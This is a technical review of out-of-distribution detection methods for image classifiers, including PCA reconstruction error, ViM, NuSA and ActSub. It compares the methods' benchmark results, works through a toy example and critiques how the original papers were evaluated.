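Ndiour and colleagues used three networks: a ResNet-20 trained on the house numbers of SVHN, the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. For OOD data, they used SVHN and shrunken LSUN scenes with the CIFAR networks, and CIFAR-10 and LSUN with the SVHN network. They fitted every model on the ID training images and tested it on held-out ID images. They scored four layers of the Wide ResNet and three layers of each of the other networks.

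The table gives AUROC in percent for the two CIFAR networks. The Mahalanobis column uses the full feature space and a shared covariance.

| ID / OOD data | Layer | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Error | Kernel likelihood | Kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| | 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| | 2 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
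| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| | 1 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| | 2 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0 | 73.6 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| | 1 | 75.0 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 75.9 |
| | 2 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| | 3 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.4 |

The top softmax probability reached 93.4% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 94.0% against LSUN, and 74.3% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

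For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the linear error was the best score at layer 0, no better than guessing at layer 1 and still poor at layer 2. Kernel PCA fixed the poor results at layers 1 and 2. Ndiour and colleagues explain that PCA captures only correlations, which is enough for normally distributed features, but that features further from the output may be far from normally distributed.

This cannot be the whole explanation. At layer 1, the likelihood from linear PCA reached 88.8%, so a linear reduction could preserve much of the difference between the two datasets. The error does not measure any difference inside the subspace. Features at layers 1 and 2 also spread over more than 90% of their directions, which may leave too little outside the subspace for the error to measure. A layer's distance from the output does not predict the failure either, since the linear error on the CIFAR-100 network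 did best at the two layers furthest from the output.

Reducing the dimension and modelling each class separately usually helped. Across all three networks, the linear likelihood beat the Mahalanobis distance by more than half a point of AUROC in ten of the 20 combinations of layer and OOD dataset, and lost by more than half a point in three. The largest gain was 13.5 points, at layer 1 of the CIFAR-10 network. Because the likelihood also drops the shared covariance, these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from the lower dimension.

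Ndiour and colleagues conclude that their method either clearly exceeds the baselines or ties with them, but they reach this conclusion by taking the best of four scores in each case. At layer 1 of the CIFAR-100 network, for example, the linear error nearly matched the Mahalanobis distance against LSUN (97.1% versus 97.3%), but the linear likelihood reached 95.1% and the kernel error 91.5%. A user without examples of the OOD data would not know which score or layer to choose.

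### Tuning and the amount of training data

The method requires choosing the share of variance to keep for PCA, and the number of dimensions and γ for kernel PCA. Ndiour and colleagues chose these settings with a coarse search that used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as auxiliary OOD data. They did not train the network on these images, which differed from the test data. This is fairer than tuning on the OOD dataset used for testing, as Lee and colleagues did for their Mahalanobis detector.

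ID data alone did not determine how large the subspace should be, so the results show how well the detector works when a suitable stand-in for the OOD data is available. The softmax baseline needs no such stand-in. The Mahalanobis baseline's results vary with how the features are pooled, and Ndiour and colleagues reported the best ones they could obtain, so that baseline had help too.

The stand-in may also have resembled the test data in unintended ways. Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images must both be shrunk to fit a CIFAR network, so settings that make the detector respond to traces of resizing would perform well on both.

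Ndiour and colleagues tested how much ID data the method needs by refitting the subspaces and distributions on smaller and smaller parts of the CIFAR-100 training set, down to 20%, or about 100 images per class. The AUROC fell by less than one point in most cases, but by more than five in a few.

### A later test of reduction before density

Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements*, isolated the effect of the lower dimension by applying PCA before the Mahalanobis distance while keeping the shared covariance. They tested this on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark with fixed networks and separate near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. They reduced the features to 128 dimensions, or 512 for ImageNet-1K.

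| ID data | Near-OOD AUROC, full | Near-OOD AUROC, reduced | Far-OOD AUROC, full | Far-OOD AUROC, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20% | 85.67% | 89.72% | 89.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.69% | 73.68% | 69.39% | 80.39% |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.93% | 73.48% | 74.72% | 82.54% |
| ImageNet-1K | 55.44% | 53.78% | 74.25% | 70.79% |

Reduction alone can therefore improve detection substantially, but it made detection worse on the largest dataset. The gains also came mostly from correcting the flaws of a weak detector. On CIFAR-100, the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 80.15% on near-OOD data and 82.92% on far-OOD data without reduction, and adding PCA changed these figures by about a tenth of a point. This suggests that PCA and the relative distance remove much of the same noise.

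### The 2022 version keeps only the error

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) dropped the likelihood in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* instead of combining it with the error. They argued that the error makes further work inside the subspace unnecessary. Their OOD results repeat the 2020 figures, but they now list the likelihood as a baseline from a 2019 paper by members of the same group. They state that these results come from per-class subspaces.

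The 2020 accuracy results do not support this choice. The linear error beat the linear likelihood in only five of the 20 combinations, and its lowest AUROC was 48.5%, while the likelihood's lowest was 81.1%.

In the CIFAR-100 rows, the 2022 paper also renumbers the 2020 paper's layers 3, 2 and 1 as 2, 1 and 0, and it omits the original layer 0. Readers of the later paper could therefore mistake the original layer 1 for the layer nearest the output. The omitted layer had a linear error AUROC of 76.8% against SVHN and 92.8% against LSUN, lower than the 79.3% and 97.1% now listed for layer 0.

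The argument for using the error alone is that it takes little computation and suits a new application, industrial defect detection. A factory has many images of good parts but few of defects, and cannot foresee every kind of defect. The 2022 detector fitted a linear PCA to features of good-part images, taken from one layer of an EfficientNet-B5 pretrained on ImageNet. It needed no defect images or class labels.

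On MVTec, a collection of 15 kinds of objects and textures, the error had an average AUROC of 98.4%. PatchCore, which stores features of small patches from good images and measures the distance to the nearest one, reached 99.1%. PatchCore did better in ten of the 15 categories, including metal nuts (100% against 96.9%) and zippers (99.4% against 96.4%). On images of magnetic tiles, the error scored higher, at 99.2% against PatchCore's 97.9%.

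Ndiour et al. argue that their detector needs little computation because it trains no new network, uses a single layer and adds only the PCA projection and its reverse to an ordinary pass through the network. Several competitors train generative models or fit distributions at many layers. Ndiour et al. overstate the difficulty of PatchCore's greedy selection of stored features by calling it NP-hard. Choosing the best possible subset is NP-hard, and the greedy method avoids solving that problem.

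In *FRE*, Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) measured their detector's speed on a server processor without a graphics card. With EfficientNet-B5, it handled 61.5 images per second and took 7.35 seconds to fit per MVTec category. With ResNet-18, it handled 251.5 images per second, but the AUROC dropped from 98.4% to 94.1%. ResNet-50 reached 94.2%, and VGG16, an older network, reached 91.1%. The choice of network thus changed the AUROC by up to 7.3 points, far more than the 0.7-point gap between the detector and PatchCore.

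*FRE* also locates defects. Each position in a convolutional feature corresponds to a region of the image, so averaging the error over the channels at each position gives a map of where the image departs from normal. Layers in the middle of the network worked best. On ResNet-50, the map's overlap with the true defect regions was 92.49% at the second of four layers and 71.26% at the last. The last layer probably does worse because layers near the output discard much of the information about position.

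### Later results in defect detection

Stronger pre-trained networks have kept the linear error competitive. In *SubspaceAD*, Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026) applied it to DINOv2 features of image patches. For each product category, they fitted one global subspace using a single good image and 30 rotated copies. Average image-level AUROC was 97.1% on MVTec and 93.2% on VisA, a second defect dataset. AnomalyDINO, which compares patches with stored ones, reached 96.6% and 87.4%.

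In *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, Pröll and Hegenbart (2026) independently repeated the one-image test with ten different choices of images and got somewhat less favourable results, 96.0% and 92.6%. UniVAD, a more complex method, scored about the same on MVTec and slightly higher on VisA.

These experiments are also relevant to choosing the subspace without OOD data. Lendering and colleagues found almost no difference between keeping 95% and 99% of the variance. When they kept 100%, the AUROC fell to 45.6% on MVTec and 35.3% on VisA. This drop was inevitable, because a subspace that contains every direction leaves no residual to measure, but they take it as confirmation that defects show up mainly in the residual. The similar results at 95% and 99% are more informative, although they may not hold for classifiers such as the ResNet-18 of 2020.

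Pröll and Hegenbart returned to the choice between one subspace and several. They grouped the patches by similarity, fitted a subspace to each of up to 128 groups and took the smallest error. They argue that a global subspace must include every direction in which any part of a product normally varies, so it misses a deviation along such a direction even in a part that should not vary that way. The global subspace needed about 940 directions to hold 99% of the variance, while the median local one needed about 312.

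On VisA, the local subspaces raised the average AUROC by 1.36 points. It rose by 2.78 points for circuit boards, which combine many different parts, but fell by 0.69 points for images of single simple objects. Two groups did worse than one (91.76% against 94.09%), partly because the larger subspace can reconstruct almost any patch and so often gives the smallest error. Per-class PCA also takes the smallest error, so it could have the same problem if its subspaces differ in size.

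A single feature element with a very large deviation can also dominate the plain error. *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) describes this weakness in a system that checks whether warning symbols appear correctly on a car's display, and proposes capping each element's squared difference before summing.

Other failures come from what the features represent. SubspaceAD scores each patch by its appearance, regardless of its position in the image. When a transistor is missing from a circuit board, the exposed board looks like normal background, so the detector can miss the defect.

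## ViM: adding the residual to the logits

Ndiour and colleagues left combining their two scores to future work. In 2022, Wang and colleagues combined the residual with the classifier's logits instead of a likelihood. Their score, ViM (short for virtual-logit matching), treats "OOD" as one more class and gives it a logit that grows with the residual norm. A trained classifier already computes the other logits, so ViM doesn't fit a density and needs no class labels.

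The residual norm and the logits miss different inputs because the residual norm does not depend on which class a feature resembles, while moving a feature within the null space does not change the logits.

### From a feature to a virtual logit

ViM computes its score from the feature z and the logits ℓ = Wz + b in five steps.

1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, and write x = z − o. The logits become ℓ = Wx, without a bias. (Wang and colleagues use W for the transposed matrix, so their formula reads o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b.)
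2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix X. Find the eigenvectors of XᵀX and keep the k with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of P.
3. Compute the residual r = x − PPᵀx and its norm ‖r‖.
4. Multiply the norm by a constant α, which is fixed for each network. It is the mean of the largest logit over the training inputs, divided by the mean of their residual norms:

   α = mean(maxᵢ ℓᵢ) / mean(‖r‖)

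5. Append α‖r‖ to the C ordinary logits as the virtual logit, apply softmax to all C + 1 values, and take the probability of the virtual class as the score:

   p₀ = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ))

The new origin makes the residual comparable to the logits. Without a bias, each logit is the inner product of x with one class's weight vector. Doubling x then doubles every logit and the residual norm. If the running example's toy classifier had biases of 0.6 and −0.6, the new origin would be (−0.6, 0, 0), where both logits are zero.

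The bias disappears completely only if some feature vector makes all the logits zero. A ViT with 768 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes generally has no such vector, so the pseudo-inverse gives the closest fit. The inexact fit does little harm if the software computes the logits with the original bias and uses o only for the residual. The open-source implementation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim* works this way.

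Step 2 also differs from ordinary PCA, which subtracts the mean feature μ. XᵀX divided by the number of training inputs equals the covariance matrix plus (μ − o)(μ − o)ᵀ. If μ is far from o, one of the k directions may therefore mostly describe where the mean is instead of variation around it.

Wang and colleagues also test the residual norm alone, as a baseline called Residual. They describe it as similar to the error used by Ndiour and colleagues, but with linear instead of nonlinear dimension reduction. This leaves out that Ndiour and colleagues also reported the error from linear PCA. The Residual baseline is therefore close to a detector that already existed in 2020, and ViM's main contribution is the way it combines the residual with the logits.

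### The equivalence with residual plus energy

Write v = α‖r‖ for the virtual logit and E for the energy term. By definition, the exponentials of the ordinary logits add up to exp(E), so

p₀ = exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(E)) and 1 − p₀ = exp(E) / (exp(v) + exp(E))

Dividing the first expression by the second and taking the log gives

log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = v − E = α‖r‖ − log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)

The left side increases with p₀, so p₀ and the difference on the right rank any set of inputs in the same order and have identical AUROC and FPR95. ViM is thus a weighted sum of two existing scores, the residual norm and the negative energy term, with α as the weight.

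The implementation in pytorch-ood uses this log form directly. One advantage is that it avoids ties between very unusual inputs. In single-precision arithmetic, p₀ rounds to exactly 1 once the log form exceeds about 17, so these inputs would all get the same score.

The log form also shows why p₀ is not a realistic probability that an input is OOD. On the training data, the virtual logit has the same mean as the largest ordinary logit, and the energy term is only slightly higher than that largest logit when one logit dominates, so an ordinary ID input can easily have a p₀ near one half. The threshold therefore has to come from the scores of ID data.

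### The running example

The toy classifier has no bias and its mean feature is zero, so the origin stays where it is and the principal subspace for k = 2 is again the plane of the first two coordinates. The largest logit is |z₁|, which averages 3.00 over the two classes. The residual norm is |z₃|, which averages 0.16. The ratio of these averages is α ≈ 18.8.

| Point | Role | Residual norm | Virtual logit | Energy term | Log-form score | p₀ |
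|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0.1 | 1.88 | 3.00 | −1.12 | 0.25 |
| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 2 | 37.6 | 3.00 | 34.6 | more than 0.999 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 4 | ID, strong response | 0.3 | 5.64 | 6.00 | −0.36 | 0.41 |

Both OOD points rank above both ID points. Neither part achieves this alone, because the residual norm is the same for points 1 and 3 and the energy term is the same for points 1 and 2. The Mahalanobis distance also failed, because it put point 4 above point 3. ViM accepts point 4 because its large logits outweigh its somewhat larger residual.

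ViM ranks the four points well, but this does not guarantee a useful threshold. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 4.6, so ViM rejects point 2 but accepts point 3, which scores lower than about 28% of ID inputs. The energy term alone rejected point 3. Adding the residual makes ViM accept it because the residual norm varies so much among ID inputs.

ViM can also miss outliers that differ only in the second coordinate. That coordinate doesn't affect the residual because it lies inside the principal subspace, and it doesn't affect the logits because it lies in the null space. The feature (3, 20, 0.1) therefore gets the same score as point 1, even though it is ten standard deviations from its class mean along that coordinate and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 100.

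Whether a real network has such directions depends partly on k. The k-dimensional subspace and the null space must share at least k − C dimensions, and more if the class weight vectors are linearly dependent, as in the toy classifier. If the weight vectors are independent and k is at most C, the two spaces need not overlap, though they may still nearly coincide in some directions.

### What the choice of α assumes

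The weight α determines how much residual offsets a given amount of energy. Wang and colleagues argue that the two should have equal importance, since the OOD data are unknown in advance. They take equal importance to mean that the virtual logit and the largest ordinary logit have the same average over the training inputs.

Because α is a ratio, it adjusts to the scale of the features. If every feature became twice as long and the weights half as large, the logits would stay the same and α would halve, so the virtual logit would not change. With a fixed α, the score would depend on the arbitrary length of the features. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe this problem in a Mahalanobis detector that subtracts a multiple of the variance of the class distances. Rescaling the features changes that detector's ranking unless the multiple changes with them, and Lee and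 Kang recommend dividing such a constant by the scale it belongs to.

Terms with equal averages can still affect the ranking unequally, because the ranking depends on how much each term varies. In the running example, the virtual logit has a standard deviation of about 2.3 among ID inputs, compared with about 1 for the energy term. Dividing α by ten changes the four scores to −2.81, 0.76, −0.52 and −5.44, and lowers the 95% threshold to about −1.1. The detector then rejects both OOD points and accepts both ID points.

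This problem is worse in the toy example than in a real network because the toy residual has only one dimension. If the residual had m independent directions of equal variance, the standard deviation of its norm would be roughly 1/√(2m) times the mean. ViM leaves 1,048 directions outside the subspace of a BiT network, which would give about 2%. Real residual directions have unequal variances and are not independent, so the norm varies more than that, but it should still vary less than in the toy example.

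ViM also makes a less visible assumption about the zero level of the logits. Adding one constant to every logit of every input changes neither the training loss nor the ranking by energy, but it changes the mean of the largest logit and therefore α. If both logits of the toy classifier were higher by 3, α would double to about 37.6. Point 3 would then score 0.05 and point 4 would score 2.28, so an ID input would outrank an OOD one.

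Ordinary training rarely shifts all the logits by the same constant. For each input, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent does not change the average bias. But two classifiers with identical predictions can have different ViM rankings.

ViM computes α from training data. New ID inputs typically have larger residuals than the training inputs, so their virtual logits are larger than intended. Setting the threshold on held-out ID data does not restore the balance between the residual and logit terms.

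The energy term also limits ViM to classifiers. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict properties of materials, had to drop the term because these networks output a single number instead of class logits. Its version of ViM fits PCA to centred features, keeps 95% of the variance and scores the residual norm. This score is linear reconstruction error, so the results do not measure how well the combined score works.

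### The ImageNet experiments

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six networks trained to classify the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. They used 200,000 random training images to estimate the principal subspace and four sets of OOD images:

- OpenImage-O, 17,632 photographs that human labellers checked one by one
- Texture, 5,160 pictures of surfaces and patterns
- iNaturalist, 10,000 photographs of plants
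- ImageNet-O, 2,000 images chosen because they fool detectors

The baselines included KL Matching, which compares an input's softmax output with the average output for each class, and ReAct, which caps large feature values before computing the energy term. The Mahalanobis baseline used only the last layer's features, because adding earlier layers lowered its average AUROC on BiT to 56%.

The results on BiT, in AUROC percentages, show what each source contributes. The second column gives the mean residual norm of the OOD images.

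| OOD data | Mean residual norm | Energy | KL Matching | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.47 | 92.95 | 76.76 | 85.70 | 89.30 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.77 | 88.96 | 80.58 | 83.10 | 91.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.59 | 65.68 | 81.57 | 80.37 | 83.87 |
| Texture | 8.16 | 81.09 | 86.92 | 97.66 | 97.33 | 98.92 |
| Average | | 78.48 | 83.63 | 84.14 | 86.62 | 90.91 |

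The gain on OpenImage-O is the best evidence that energy and the residual complement each other. Separately they scored 84.77% and 80.58%, while ViM scored 91.54%. Averaged over the four datasets, ViM also had the lowest FPR95, 41.46%, compared with 53.34% for Mahalanobis, 56.23% for the residual and 79.68% for energy.

The average AUROC on the other networks rose too, but usually by less.

| Network | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
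|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 | 90.91 |
| ViT | 94.90 | 92.93 | 96.02 | 96.23 |
| RepVGG | 76.36 | 84.19 | 86.07 | 87.81 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.08 | 87.01 | 88.33 | 89.22 |
| Swin | 87.77 | 92.88 | 92.16 | 94.11 |
| DeiT | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.03 | 85.25 |

ViM had the highest average on all six networks. Its lead over the next-best method was 4.29 points on BiT, the result the paper's abstract reports, but only 0.21 on ViT and 0.22 on DeiT. On ViT, Mahalanobis did slightly better than ViM on iNaturalist (99.54% against 99.41%) and ImageNet-O (92.81% against 92.55%). These comparisons predate the correction for feature length in *Mahalanobis++*.

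The combination improved on its own parts more consistently. In 23 of the 24 pairings of network and OOD dataset, ViM had a higher AUROC than both energy and the residual. The exception was ResNet-50d on ImageNet-O, where the residual alone scored 81.15% and ViM 81.02%. (This count reads ViM's result for DeiT on ImageNet-O as 75.30%. The paper prints 95.30%, which does not fit the average it states.)

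ViM does less well on DeiT when measured by FPR95. It averaged 69.95%, and five of the eight baselines did better, including the top softmax probability at 66.43%. The residual alone had an FPR95 of 74.13% on this network, so adding it to the logits may improve the overall ranking but still leave many OOD inputs below the 95% threshold.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier later found that residual-based scores, including ViM, were among the best detectors on fine-tuned ViTs, while other detectors did best on convolutional networks.

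### How far the test images favour the residual

Two of the four OOD datasets suit the residual particularly well. One of them, ImageNet-O, consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). This selection handicaps detectors based on the logits, and the top softmax probability reached an AUROC of only 57.12% on ImageNet-O with BiT. Without ImageNet-O, ViM would average 93.25% on BiT and the best competitor would be ReAct with 90.34%. ViM's lead would shrink from 4.29 points to 2.9.

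The test sets also contain images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each set for objects belonging to an ImageNet-1K class.

| OOD dataset | Images showing an ID object |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| Texture, as used for ViM | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |

Wang and colleagues had already removed four categories of texture that overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed". The remaining overlaps are often incidental, such as a picture labelled "striped" that shows a zebra. A detector that correctly accepts the zebra as in-distribution gets a lower score.

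This makes ViM's best result, a 98.92% AUROC on Texture with BiT, harder to interpret. ViM accepted only 4.69% of the Texture images at the 95% threshold, so if 20% of them show an ID object, it rejected at least three quarters of those. It may be responding more to the close-up, repetitive look of the pictures than to the absence of a familiar object. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the detector is for, but the result doesn't clearly show that ViM detects unfamiliar content. The results on OpenImage-O and iNaturalist are better evidence of that.

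### Choosing the subspace and changing the weight

Wang and colleagues set k to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 feature dimensions and to 512 for the rest. They call the number of classes a natural choice for k, because earlier work represented each class by one direction. For networks with fewer feature dimensions than classes, they recommend setting k between a third and two thirds of the feature dimension. On both BiT and ViT, the results changed little over a wide range of k.

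The variance rule in the first section chooses k from the eigenvalues of a particular network, whereas ViM uses a fixed rule. The fixed rule is simpler, but it can put many low-variance directions inside the subspace, and the residual does not measure deviations along them.

A subspace that is too small causes the opposite problem. With k = 1 in the running example, the residual includes the second coordinate, along which ID inputs vary considerably. The weight α falls to about 1.85, and the score of point 2 drops from 34.6 to 1.14. Both OOD points still rank above the ID points, but they fall below the 95% threshold of about 4.5, so the detector now misses them. The stability that Wang and colleagues observed is therefore an experimental result for their networks and does not follow from the formula.

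They also multiplied α by a range of factors. A larger factor gives more weight to the residual and a smaller one to the logits. Overall, the unmodified value worked best on both networks. Other values improved the results on some kinds of OOD data, but it was hard to improve them on all the datasets at once.

Someone with suitable OOD examples could still tune the weight. Lee and Kang studied the risks of tuning the constant in their Mahalanobis detector this way. Choosing it on the OOD dataset later used for testing inflated the AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 points on CIFAR-100, compared with choosing it on other OOD datasets. Choosing it on a separate validation dataset caused no inflation on either benchmark. ViM's α is also a single number, so a separate validation dataset would probably suffice for it too, although Lee and Kang did not test this.

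### Cost per input

Once the network has computed a feature, ViM needs one extra matrix multiplication to compute the residual. With BiT's 2,048 feature dimensions and k = 1,000, this takes about 2.1 million multiplications, nearly the same as the final layer that produces the 1,000 logits. Storing the directions outside the subspace also takes about as much memory as storing that layer's weights.

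Wang and colleagues timed the detectors on a server processor, using features they had already extracted. For the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O, ViM took 1.49 seconds, less than 0.1 milliseconds per image. KL Matching took 250 seconds, and the Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds, about 120 milliseconds per image.

This comparison exaggerates how much computation the Mahalanobis distance inherently requires. Multiplying by the full inverse covariance separately for each of 1,000 classes takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image on BiT. Transforming the feature and the class means once turns the Mahalanobis distance into an ordinary Euclidean distance and reduces this to about 6 million. ViM would need about 4 million, including the logits. ViM therefore has a large practical advantage only over software that omits this shortcut.

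### The weak case and the limits of the original network

iNaturalist was ViM's weakest result relative to its competitors on BiT. Its AUROC of 89.30% was third, behind KL Matching at 92.95% and ReAct at 91.45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual contains little information about these images, which have the smallest mean residual norm of the four datasets. They add that telling plant species apart requires attention to fine differences between classes, which the residual ignores.

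The BiT table supports this explanation, since the residual's AUROC rises in the same order as its mean norm. But the residual still helped on iNaturalist, where ViM beat energy alone by 4.83 points. Part of the shortfall comes from the energy term, which scored 84.47% while KL Matching got 92.95% from the same classifier's softmax outputs. Even the top softmax probability reached 87.92%. A better way of using the class information might therefore help more on these images than a better residual.

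Photographs of plants are not inherently difficult for the residual either. It reached 98.57% on iNaturalist with ViT and 98.89% with Swin. Both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which covers many more categories than ImageNet-1K. With DeiT, a transformer without that pre-training, the residual reached 91.32%. The three networks differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that broader training makes plants easier to distinguish in feature space.

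The choice of network can also make detection harder. On the Texture dataset, ViM's AUROC was 95.34% with ViT and 98.92% with BiT, although it was higher with ViT on the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViT responds strongly to local patches, so a texture that matches part of an object from the training data is hard to distinguish from in-distribution images, even when the whole object is absent.

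The ViM paper lists this dependence on the original features as a limitation, along with smaller gains when residuals are small. Since ViM does not retrain the network, it keeps the classifier's accuracy but cannot recover differences that the features lack. The paper's comparison with MOS, which fine-tunes BiT using groups of related classes, illustrates the trade-off. MOS reached 98.15% on iNaturalist, almost nine points above ViM, but only 82.35% on Texture and 60.62% on ImageNet-O.

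## Subspaces taken from the classifier's weights

ViM misses outliers that deviate along directions that have high variance in ID features but no effect on the logits. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it includes these directions in the principal subspace. Another option is to rank directions by their effect on the logits, which depends only on the final layer's weight matrix W.

### Null space and PCA residual

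Each row of W is the weight vector of one class. A feature is the sum of a part in the span of these vectors, which produces the logits, and a part in the null space of W, which does not affect them. The PCA residual instead lies along directions in which ID features barely vary.

In the running example, the weight vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). They span the first axis, so the null space contains the second and third coordinates, while the PCA residual for k = 2 contains only the third.

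| Point | Role | Residual norm | Length in the null space | Share in the span of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.948 |
| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 2 | 2.24 | 0.802 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.365 |
| 4 | ID, strong response | 0.3 | 2.02 | 0.948 |
| 95% threshold | | about 0.39 | about 3.9 | about 0.50 |

The length in the null space detects neither OOD point. Ordinary variation along the second coordinate hides the deviation of point 2, which the residual norm detects easily. But the null-space length does detect the feature (3, 20, 0.1), which ViM scores the same as point 1.

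This difference would vanish at full neural collapse, because ID features would vary in the same subspace that the weights span. The two methods can therefore give different results only to the extent that a network has not collapsed.

### NuSA: the share of a feature that reaches the logits

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) starts from the fact that moving a layer's input any distance along the null space leaves the output unchanged. The paper shows an image buried in null-space noise for which the network gives the same output as for the original.

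They extend this argument to deeper layers, claiming that an input whose feature lies in a layer's null space can be added to any image without changing the output. This generally fails because, with nonlinear activation functions, the feature of a sum is not the sum of the features. Changing an image leaves a deeper layer's output unchanged only if the resulting change in the feature entering that layer lies in its null space.

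Their score, NuSA (null space analysis), is the share of a feature's length that lies in the span of the weight vectors:

NuSA(z) = ‖P_W z‖ / ‖z‖, with P_W = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

A high value means the input is likely ID. The score is also the cosine of the angle between the feature and the span. In the running example, the formula for P_W is undefined because the two weight vectors are opposite, so WWᵀ has no inverse. Using an orthonormal basis of the span avoids this problem, and Cook and colleagues compute one with a QR decomposition.

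The last column of the table gives the NuSA scores. Points 1 and 4 score the same because point 4 is roughly twice point 1, and NuSA divides by the feature's length. NuSA rejects point 3, whose projection onto the first axis is short even for its small length. It accepts point 2, since about 30% of ID inputs have a lower score. The feature (3, 20, 0.1) scores only 0.15, so NuSA rejects it.

### The training term and its direction

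Cook and colleagues did not use NuSA only as a post-hoc score. They added it to the training loss, summed over the fully connected layers:

loss + λ Σ_l ‖P(W_l) x_l‖ / ‖x_l‖

Here x_l is the input to layer l, and λ sets the weight of the new term. At test time, the method rejects an input if its NuSA score is too low.

As printed, these two rules conflict. Minimising the loss with a positive λ moves the training features into the null space and lowers their NuSA scores, but the test treats low scores as a sign of an outlier. The paper's explanation is also inconsistent, because it describes maximising the null-space projection of the training data and then flagging inputs whose null-space projection is large. Reversing the sign of the term would make the loss consistent with the test rule, but the paper reports λ = 0.1, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

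The experiments used CIFAR-10, with features from a Wide ResNet. A small fully connected network with 64 inputs and one hidden layer learned to classify these features into two to nine "known" classes, and the remaining classes served as outliers. Training with the NuSA term barely changed classification accuracy.

For detection, Cook and colleagues averaged the results over all 252 ways of choosing five known classes. NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three:

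- k-nearest neighbours, which measures the distance to nearby training points
- the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours
- Angle-Based Outlier Detection, which uses the distances and angles between points

Cook and colleagues plotted the scores for one choice of known classes. NuSA's average scores for known and unknown inputs appeared farther apart than those of these three detectors, but its scores were more spread out and overlapped more. The same thing happens to point 2 in the running example. Cook and colleagues present NuSA's integration into the classifier as its advantage, since it requires no second model.

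This test was easier than detecting new objects because the Wide ResNet had been trained on all ten classes, including those treated as unknown, and had learned to tell them apart. The detection tests also compared the NuSA-trained network only with outside detectors, so they do not show whether the training term improved detection.

Wang and colleagues later applied NuSA, without its training term, to their BiT network. It reached an AUROC of 95.50% on Texture, compared with 81.09% for the energy term, so the null space of an ordinary classifier contains useful information. The residual norm did better than NuSA on both Texture and iNaturalist. This gap might come from the form of the score, since NuSA is a ratio and the residual norm is a length. The number of directions does not explain it, because BiT's null space has about as many dimensions as ViM leaves outside its principal subspace.

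### Decisive and insignificant directions

NuSA treats every direction outside the null space alike, although some of them barely change the logits. In 2025, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced this strict division with a ranking. Their detector, ActSub, uses the singular value decomposition

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal directions in feature space. Moving a feature by one unit along the i-th direction changes the logit vector by a distance of σᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of Σ. The directions with σᵢ = 0 span the null space.

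Moving a feature along p = W⁺**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones, changes the logits, so p is outside the null space, but every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Zöngür and colleagues computed p for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found that it aligned almost perfectly with the singular direction of W that has the smallest nonzero singular value. But p also overlapped with many of the high-variance directions found by PCA, most strongly with the one of greatest variance. A real network can therefore have a direction like the second coordinate of the running example.

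ActSub computes its score as follows.

1. Sort the directions by singular value. The projection of a feature onto the first k is its decisive part, and the rest is its insignificant part.
2. Choose k so that the two parts have nearly equal average lengths on the training data.
3. Compare the insignificant part with those of a random 10% of the training data. Take the average cosine similarity s to the N most similar ones, and compute A = −log(1 − s). The logarithm spreads out similarities that would otherwise fall in a narrow range.
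4. Apply an activation-shaping method to the decisive part, compute logits from the result, and take their energy term B.
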